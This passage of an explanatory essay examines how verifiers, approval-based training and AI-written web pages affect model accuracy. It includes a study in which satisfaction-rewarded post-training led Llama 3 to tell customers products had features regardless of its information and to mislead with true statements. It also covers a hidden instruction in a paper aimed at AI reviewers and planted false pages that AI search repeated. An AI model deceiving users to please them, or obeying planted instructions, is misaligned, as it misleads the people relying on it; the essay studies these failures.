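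When Llama-3 chose the summaries, the result was about the same as choosing at random, although Llama-3 wrote higher-scoring summaries than Llama-2. Llama-2 did better at choosing among its own summaries. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 favoured examples that were easy to learn, and point out that it could also draw on articles outside its original training set. A model that writes better summaries is therefore not always better at verifying them, and a developer needs to measure how often a verifier accepts good and bad examples before relying on it.

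These scores are a poor measure of factual accuracy, because a summary that reports a bridge as open shares nearly all its words with one that reports it as closed.

### Repeated checking leads to the verifier's view

A verifier with slightly wrong information can improve a model at first and harm it later. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a loop in which a model generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the next model trains only on the accepted items.

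Suppose a bridge is 100 metres long, the first model's estimate is 90, and the verifier's estimate is about 102. The model produces figures scattered around 90, and the verifier rejects those too far from 102. The figures it keeps are higher on average, so the next model's estimate is higher too. If each round closes half of the remaining gap to 102, the estimates are as follows.

| Round | Estimate (metres) | Error (metres) |
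|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 10 |
| 1 | 96 | 4 |
| 2 | 99 | 1 |
| 3 | 100.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 101.25 | 1.25 |
| Eventually | 102 | 2 |

The estimate is most accurate after three rounds, but a developer would have to measure the bridge to know when to stop. Here even the final estimate is better than the first. If the first had been 99 metres, the final estimate would have had twice its error.

Yi and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear regression, a standard method for estimating how one quantity depends on others. If θ<sub>k</sub> is the estimate after k rounds and θ<sub>c</sub> is the centre of what the verifier believes, then

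E‖θ<sub>k</sub> − θ<sub>c</sub>‖² ≤ ρ<sup>2k</sup> E‖θ<sub>0</sub> − θ<sub>c</sub>‖² + noise

where ρ is less than 1. The first term shrinks every round, and the noise disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The estimate therefore approaches θ<sub>c</sub>, whether or not θ<sub>c</sub> is the truth. A stricter verifier gets it there faster but doesn't change where it ends up.

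The researchers tested the idea on a program that draws handwritten digits, starting with only 500 real images. In each round, a verifier trained on 60,000 real images kept the most realistic tenth of the program's drawings. After 40 rounds, the best version scored 21.17 on a measure of how much drawings differ from real images, where lower is better. A program trained directly on all 60,000 images scored 17.56. Selection had evidently passed on to the program most of what the verifier had learned.

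Weaker verifiers stopped helping sooner, and some made the drawings worse. Even the strongest verifier reduced variety by rejecting too many examples of the forms that were hard for the program to draw.

A small language model trained for 15 rounds on its own news summaries also improved and then levelled off when a verifier chose which summaries to train it on. Without selection, its score stayed near where it began. As in Feng and colleagues' experiment, the verifier chose summaries by comparing them with ones that people had written.

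The proof covers only linear regression, and Yi and colleagues caution that language may have no single correct model to approach. It also assumes that the loop discards the original data after the first round. Keeping that data, or adding new measurements of the bridge, would also pull the estimate toward the facts. Without either, the verifier's own knowledge limits how accurate the model can remain.

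### When the check is approval

Post-training often rewards answers that people like, which favours the truth only if the raters can recognise a falsehood. For example, a rater who has never seen a particular bridge may prefer the more convenient answer about it.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in simulated shopping conversations. An assistant received information about products, while the customer could see only their prices. The customer wanted a particular feature. In a third of the conversations, the researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, in another third they told it that the product lacked the feature, and in the rest they gave it no information either way.

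They compared Llama 3 8B before and after post-training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Another model classified what the assistant had claimed.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the product had the feature, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before this training, the assistant's information supported about 73% of its claims to customers that the product had the feature. Afterwards, it supported 39%. If the claims had been unrelated to that information, the figure would have been 33%.

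After the training, more than 80% of the answers received the highest satisfaction rating, well up from before. A customer who sees only prices cannot tell whether a claim about a feature is true, and is likely to be happier with "yes" than with "no".

The assistant did not seem to have lost the information. Liang and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions and used its probabilities as a measure of what it "believed". They then calculated a *Bullshit Index*,

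BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the probability that the model gives to a statement and whether it asserts the statement to the customer. The index rose from 0.379 to 0.665, which means that its assertions depended less on its own stored information.

A model can score zero on the index and still be inaccurate. It would do so if it always asserted the opposite of what it had stored, or if it consistently reported mistaken information. Even so, the index lets researchers test Hicks, Humphries and Slater's charge of indifference, and here the degree of indifference depended on how the developers had trained the model.

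Checking each sentence against the facts would not catch *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead, as when an assistant praises an investment fund's past returns but leaves out its high risk. Liang and colleagues found that paltering became more common after the training, and that its estimated harm to customers' decisions nearly doubled.

The main experiment used two fairly small models in an artificial shop, so its numbers may not apply to commercial assistants, whose developers combine several kinds of feedback. A model that rates text can also be misled by instructions in the text. Retraction Watch reports that a published biomechanics paper contained a hidden instruction for AI reviewers to give it a good review, placed in a figure in tiny type the same colour as the graph. The publisher retracted the paper.

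### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics has the strictest verifiers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems.

According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

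OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

OpenAI said an internal audit found the error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

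Infobae also quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked, which are the majority. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

Those failures matter for judging the unchecked proofs. Suppose a model proposes one proof for each of 4,000 problems, and 400 are right. A reviewer who accepts 90% of right proofs and 20% of wrong ones would pass 360 right proofs and 720 wrong ones. Lean should avoid this problem because it rejects any proof with an invalid step. To judge results without a Lean proof, readers need to know how often the model fails and how OpenAI chose what to publish.

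Checking by hand is slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts and found seven notable, only one of which had a Lean proof. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who could not make sense of a paper on one of his favourite problems. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about one of the best-known results, and its answer described the result as a serious hallucination. That answer is hard to weigh without knowing how often the model gives the same one for correct proofs.

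OpenAI had earlier published smaller sets of results. In February, it presented attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August, it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and all ten results had a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought that in October, too, OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first.

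Even a valid Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean, under any assumptions its author added. Someone still has to confirm that the paper claims to prove the same statement. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written argument. Hansen believes that the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. A model trained on the paper would then learn an argument that no computer had checked.

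OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, argues that the Lean code released later proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. If so, the announcement could be misleading even if every step of the proof is valid.

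OpenAI records corrections to the 722 manuscripts as new versions and keeps the old ones public. A developer training a model on these files would therefore have to remove the withdrawn papers and outdated versions, then decide whether to keep results that Lean hasn't checked.

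## Observation: AI-written text on the web and in AI answers

OpenAI published its manuscripts as the work of a model, but most web pages carry no such label. To estimate how much web text is AI-written, researchers run samples of pages through a *detector*, a program that uses wording and sentence patterns to predict whether a model wrote a text. The estimates depend heavily on which pages researchers sample and what they count as AI-written. For new pages, they range from 2.5% to 74%, and both figures come from the same study.

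### Four studies of the web

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web that Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive, made between January 2021 and July 2026. A detector called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (written by a person) to 1 (written by a model), and the researchers counted pages that scored at least 0.2 as showing signs of AI authorship or editing. In July 2026, 10% of the sampled pages met this threshold, but many of the sampled pages were older than ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

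The higher figure covers only pages whose code includes a date. Pew Research Center, which published the essay, says in its methodology that 10% to 15% of the pages in each snapshot include a date, so the figure is based on at most about 1,500 pages. If it held for every page written since ChatGPT appeared, and 1% of older pages passed the cut-off by mistake, an overall share of 10% would mean that only about 26% of the pages in the July snapshot were new. If the actual share of new pages was higher, AI text must be rarer on new pages without a date than on those with one.

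AI text is also much more common on commercial sites than on those of universities and government agencies.

| Type of address | Flagged as AI, first half of 2021 | Flagged as AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| .org | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The last figure for .gov comes from only about five of 669 pages, so it may not reflect a real increase. These figures suggest that people still write nearly all the pages on agency and university sites, which publish many of the records that other sites copy.

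Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked only at new pages. They drew monthly samples for August 2022 to May 2025 from the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages. They tested the longest paragraph in the earliest stored copy of each page, excluding pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. By the first half of 2025, their detector classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

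This matches the Pew figure, but the two results are not independent. Both teams used detectors from Pangram, so any weakness the detectors share would affect both results. Pangram also gave Dolezal and colleagues a grant to cover the use of its detector, but they applied for it after choosing the detector in their own tests, and the company had no role in the study. The periods also differ, since one figure describes pages that were new in early 2025 and the other describes everything dated between late 2022 and July 2026.

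*74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025) reports results from a detector built by Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools. The sample had one page per site, and Ahrefs' crawler first found each page in April 2025. Graphite, another firm, used a detector called Surfer on web addresses from Common Crawl. *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (Axios, 2025) reports that AI-generated articles briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024, and that the two then stayed roughly level. Axios contrasts this with a 2022 report from Europol, the EU's police agency, which estimated that 90% of all online content would be AI-generated by 2026.

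| Study | Sample | Detector | What counts as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 pages of any age, July 2026 | Open Pangram | A score of 0.2 or more | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages in that sample with a date after ChatGPT's release | Open Pangram | A score of 0.2 or more | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, first half of 2025 | Pangram v3 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 35% |
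| Law | 900,000 new pages, one per site, April 2025 | Ahrefs' own | Any AI text at all | 74.2% |
| Law | The same pages | Ahrefs' own | Nothing but AI text | 2.5% |
| Axios on Graphite | 65,000 web addresses, 2020 to 2025 | Surfer | An AI-generated article | About half since late 2024 |

Law classed 71.7% of the pages as a mixture of human and AI text. Counting a page as AI-written only if its share of AI text is above a mid-range cut-off brings the Ahrefs figures close to the others. Of the mixed pages, 20.5% were 41% to 70% AI and 15.5% were 71% to 99% AI. Including the wholly AI-written pages, about 28% of all the pages were more than 40% AI. Law's wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the percentages are shares of the mixed pages or of all the pages. If they are shares of all the pages, the total is about 39%. Both totals are fairly close to 35%.

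Graphite's figure is higher, probably because it covers only articles. Much of the web is shop listings, contact pages and forum threads, and a company has more reason to generate an article that might attract readers from a search engine than one of these pages.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector misses some AI pages and flags some human ones. If s is the share of AI pages that it catches, f the share of human pages that it wrongly flags, and a the true share of AI pages, then

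share flagged = a × s + (1 − a) × f

Solving for the true share gives

a = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

The table applies this to a detector that catches 90% of AI pages.

| Human pages wrongly flagged | True share if 35% are flagged | True share if 10% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | 10% |
| 5% | 35% | 6% |
| 15% | 27% | Impossible |

The bottom-right combination is impossible because a detector that wrongly flags 15% of human-written pages would flag at least 15% of a web written entirely by people.

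People wrote nearly all of the pages published before ChatGPT, so the share of those pages that a detector flags approximates its false-positive rate. Pew Research Center reports that Open Pangram flagged about 1% of them, and that Pangram's commercial detector flagged very few. The top row is therefore the most realistic for Pew's figures. A false-positive rate of 15% would apply to recent pages only if people's own writing had become far more likely to trigger the detector since 2022. Some of it may have, because people who use chatbots can pick up the chatbots' writing habits.

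It is harder to measure how many AI pages a detector misses on the real web, because nobody knows which pages are AI-written. If Open Pangram caught only 70% of them, the 35% would correspond to a true share of 49%. Dolezal and colleagues tested four detectors on texts whose origin they knew, and the one they chose made no mistakes on texts longer than 50 words. But they used only 20 AI texts and 20 human texts for each range of lengths, and a detector that misses 14% of AI texts would still catch all 20 about once in 20 tests. The AI texts were also unedited, while someone who wants to hide a model's work can reword it or run it through a tool made for that purpose.

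Other detectors did much worse. Binoculars caught 62% of AI texts of up to ten words but wrongly flagged 35% of human ones. Putting AI text inside a web page's code lowered the share it caught from 100% to 89%. DivEye mostly failed to separate human from AI text in languages other than English. The detector the researchers chose also missed the output of two models that predate ChatGPT, though few people are likely to have used those to write web pages.

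As a further check, Pew ran 62,370 pages through both of Pangram's detectors, which agreed on 96% of them. But two detectors that each flagged 5% of pages at random would still agree on about 90%, because both would pass most pages. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. Detectors of this quality are useful for following a trend across thousands of pages, but not for deciding whether AI wrote a particular page.

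Mistakes of this kind could badly distort a figure like Ahrefs' 74%, which counts a page if any part of it looks AI-written. Suppose a detector examines a page in ten pieces and has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each human-written piece, independently of the others. The chance that it flags at least one piece of a wholly human-written page is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. Law gives no error rates for the Ahrefs detector, so nobody outside the company can correct the 74% for these mistakes.

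Word counts, which don't rely on an AI detector, show a similar trend. Bestvater and colleagues found that in pages dated after ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about twice as common between early 2023 and 2026, and the use of words such as "delve" and "tapestry" more than doubled. The words had nearly reached their present level by the second half of 2023, while em dashes increased mostly in 2025 and 2026. People may also have changed how they write, but the pattern would be odd if models had written hardly any of these pages.

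### From web pages to a training corpus

Before training, developers filter out spam, duplicates and badly written pages from what a crawler collects. These filters may remove AI text and human text at different rates, so the share of AI text in the training corpus can differ greatly from its share of the crawl. Suppose models wrote 10% of the collected pages. If the filters keep 40% of human pages but only 20% of AI pages, AI text makes up about 5% of the remaining pages. If the filters select for fluent prose and keep 60% of AI pages but only 30% of human pages, AI text makes up about 18%.

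Dolezal and colleagues argue that models trained on newly collected web text will inevitably learn from a large amount of AI writing. That may be true of the newest text, but a corpus can also include decades of older pages, books and papers. These lower the overall share of AI text but don't improve what the corpus contains about recent events.

Outsiders can rarely check the result. The recipe for Olmo 3 is unusually open and gives the share of the mixture that came from web pages, but not the number of those pages that models wrote. Developers of commercial models usually describe their training data in even less detail. They may also add synthetic text on purpose, and a survey of the web can't measure how much.

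A developer could use a detector to filter out AI-written pages. If 35% of newly collected pages are AI-written, and the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly removes 1% of the human pages, about 5% of the remaining pages are AI-written. But a detector responds to style, so it would remove accurate synthetic text and keep rumours written by people. It would also wrongly remove a larger share of human writing that resembles a model's, which may include the formal prose of reference works.

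Using only text from before ChatGPT's release avoids most of these errors and needs no detector, but answers about anything that has changed since then will be out of date.

### Are AI-written pages less accurate?

AI-written pages can be accurate, so the share of pages written by AI does not measure the share that are false. To test whether the two are related, Dolezal and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini pick out up to five checkable claims per page, such as dates and statistics, and asked 50 people to search for evidence about them. The share of claims these people refuted was no higher in months with more AI text. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.19) and could easily be due to chance.

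The test was too small to rule out a real effect. Each person checked claims from five pages, so the whole study covered at most 250 pages, or seven or eight a month. Error rates from so few pages vary widely from month to month, which tends to hide any trend. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation also has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant.

The definition of an error is probably a more serious problem. The researchers counted a claim as false only if the checkers found evidence against it. If a model invents the opening year of a small-town museum and no other page gives the year, the right verdict is "not enough evidence", so the invention isn't counted as an error. Theory predicts this kind of unsupported claim when a model writes about facts that its corpus lacks. A better test would check the claims in AI and human pages on the same subjects from the same month against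 records such as the museum's deeds.

The study found that AI pages were more similar to one another in content than human pages were, scoring 33% higher on a standard measure of similarity between pairs of pages (0.070 against 0.053). This doesn't show whether AI pages repeat one another's errors, because both scores are low and two pages can cover the same topic without sharing any mistakes.

### The pages that people read

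Most web pages have few readers, so we can't learn much about what people see by counting pages. EMARKETER's *Google doesn't penalize AI content* describes a second Ahrefs analysis, which covered 600,000 pages that ranked near the top of Google's results for 100,000 search terms. Ahrefs found some AI text on 86.5% of these pages, though pages written wholly by AI rarely ranked first. This analysis has the same weakness as the company's earlier one, because it counted pages with even a trace of apparent AI text.

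A page's ranking is also an imperfect guide to how many people read it, particularly now that Google often puts an AI-written answer above the list of results. A page that nobody visits can still reach many people if a search system uses it to write such an answer.

### A false page can reach an answer within a day

A search system can report a bridge closure the same morning, but it can pick up a false page just as fast. Closed-book answers change only when developers release a new model, so both true and false information reach them more slowly. Search Engine Journal makes this distinction in discussing several false answers from 2025 and 2026, when nobody had retrained the models after the false pages appeared and before the answers repeated them.

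Lily Ray, a search engine consultant, describes one such case in *The AI Slop Loop*. In 2025 she asked Perplexity, an AI search service, for the latest news in her field. It described a September "Perspective" update to Google's ranking system that had never happened. It cited two posts on marketing agencies' blogs, both of which Ray judged to be AI-written. She reports that ChatGPT and Google's own AI services later described the update too.

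Ray thinks one automated site invented the detail and others copied it, until search systems found several sources for it. She calls this a working theory and hasn't traced the copying page by page. If she is right, the search systems treated copies of one invention as independent reports.

As a test, Ray published an AI-generated article in January 2026 about another imaginary Google update. The article said that Google had approved the update over leftover pizza. Within 24 hours Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, presented the update as real. ChatGPT also repeated the story, but with a caveat that it didn't match Google's official announcements. Ray's page was the only source at first, so the story didn't have to be repeated on other sites before AI answers picked it up.

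Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter whom Ray had tipped off, tried something similar on his own little-visited website. He invented a South Dakota hot-dog-eating contest for technology journalists and put himself in first place. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said that Google and ChatGPT repeated the claim within a day. According to his BBC article, which Ray quotes, Anthropic's chatbot Claude did not.

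Germain says he wrote the page himself, so a perfectly accurate detector of AI text would have passed it. The text was unreliable because it wasn't based on any contest, and that would be true whoever or whatever wrote it.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried and failed to displace him with her own contest. Germain thinks his version had an advantage because other pages had already mentioned it, including his BBC article explaining that it was false. If he is right, an article that exposes a made-up claim can make that claim more prominent in search.

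Google told the BBC that such failures happen in "data voids", subjects with very little coverage on the web, and that it was working to stop them. A spokesperson also said that most of the examples involved searches people wouldn't really make. That is a fair description of the hot dog example, but many rare and new facts also have only one or two sources, and models most need search for these facts. Germain reports finding companies that used the same trick for health products and financial advice.

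Deliberate attacks can work in much the same way. Search Engine Journal cites 2024 research in which adding a few specially written passages to a collection of documents was enough to control a system's answers to chosen questions.

Some AI-written pages now serve as reference works. The same article describes Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 with 885,279 articles that its model, Grok, had written or rewritten. Its entry on the singer Feist gave May 2021 as the date of her father's death and cited a 2017 article, so a reader could tell from the dates alone that the citation couldn't support the claim.

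### Oumi's test of Google's AI Overviews

Search can still help on average, even though some of the pages it supplies are false. At the request of the New York Times, the startup Oumi tested Google's search engine on 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, reports that the AI Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% of the time in February 2026, after Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3.

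In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave wrong information 28% of the time without search. If the two tests are roughly comparable, search removed about two-thirds of the errors. Google also said that AI Overviews were more accurate than the model alone. Search therefore seems to help much more than it hurts for questions with settled answers on the web.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the company's method in more detail. GPT-5 compared each overview with the known answer. Then Oumi's model, HallOumi++, checked whether the pages Google cited supported every claim in the overview. This second check was possible for only 1,609 of the Gemini 3 overviews, because the researchers had to find the exact passages Google had cited.

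| Gemini 3 overviews | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

An unsupported claim may still be true. An overview can give the right date and add a detail that Gemini learned in training, or that appears elsewhere on the cited page. Webb acknowledges that Google doesn't disclose exactly what text its system reads before it answers. The result still matters to users, because anyone who follows the links in most of these overviews won't find support for every claim.

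Google's overviews seem to have become less well supported as they became more accurate. On the 158 questions where Oumi could compare both versions of Google's system, the share of overviews that were correct rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The rise amounts to only about eight fewer wrong answers and could be due to chance, though chance is less likely to explain the fall.

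The Times article says that 37% of *correct* answers were "ungrounded" in October and 56% in February. According to Webb, those percentages are shares of all 158 overviews, including the incorrect ones. As shares of the correct answers, the figures are about 42% and 60%, so the ungrounded share still rose but was somewhat higher in both months.

The article's examples show that answers can go wrong in several ways. Google's system gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, although a Jamaican newspaper had reported the opening in May 1986. One of the pages it cited, on Wikipedia, gave both years. In another case, the system stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joining the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the Hall's list of members, which correctly included him.

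Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people actually search for. The mistakes probably make little difference, since Webb notes that Gemini models score within about three points of their SimpleQA results on a corrected version. The second objection is stronger. Oumi's analysis multiplied the error rate by Google's five trillion searches a year to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That assumes every search produces an AI Overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question, but many people are only looking for a shop's website.

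Oumi sells tools for building models like the judge it used, so it benefits when unsupported claims get attention. It checked the judge by hand on a small sample, including 25 accurate overviews, and found few mistakes.

### Closed-book scores in 2026

Models' closed-book scores have risen, though one might expect them to fall if AI-written text were already damaging what models learn. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests factual recall in several fields. It reports accuracy (the share of all questions a model answers correctly) and an index that also deducts points for wrong answers. The best results on both measures were higher later in 2026.

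| Edition of the results | Highest accuracy | Highest index |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, with GPT-5.5 | 57% (GPT-5.5) | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
| Artificial Analysis, with GPT-6 Astra | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Artificial Analysis, with Gemini 4 | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

Between the last two editions, the best index rose by ten points while the best accuracy barely changed. A model can raise its index just by guessing less. In the latest edition, Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and an index of 46. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, it answered about 22% of the questions wrong and declined to answer the other 10%.

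The lowest "hallucination rate" in the middle edition was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer. MiniCPM5-1B almost certainly stores far fewer facts than the leading models, so it presumably declined nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly.

Instructions can change the scores as well. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes how the research institute runs a 1,000-question test that Google developed from SimpleQA. Without added instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that wrong guesses carried no penalty, and the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI retired the older scores because they had partly measured willingness to guess. It also suspects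 that one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, had seen the test questions in training.

Even a perfectly measured rise in accuracy would not reveal the effect of AI-written text, because developers change many things from one model to the next. The best accuracy rose by 11 points between the first and last editions in the table. AI-written web pages might have lowered it by 5 points while larger models and better training raised it by 16. Or synthetic text might have raised it by 5 points, by repeating facts that the older models had failed to store, while everything else raised it by 6.

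The choice of questions can also hide damage. Google's version of SimpleQA is based on questions that people picked because they were hard for GPT-4, so most of the answers were probably on the web before AI-written pages became common. Developers who keep their old training text still have those answers. Programmers and others are publishing less, but the resulting lack of data about recent events would hardly affect scores on such a test.

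To isolate the effect of AI-written web pages on factual accuracy, a developer would have to train the same model on two corpora that differ only in those pages. The test questions would need to separate common facts from rare ones, and facts from before 2022 from later ones. Both models would probably give Shakespeare's birth year correctly, but they might not both give the correct opening year for a small museum that opened in 2025.
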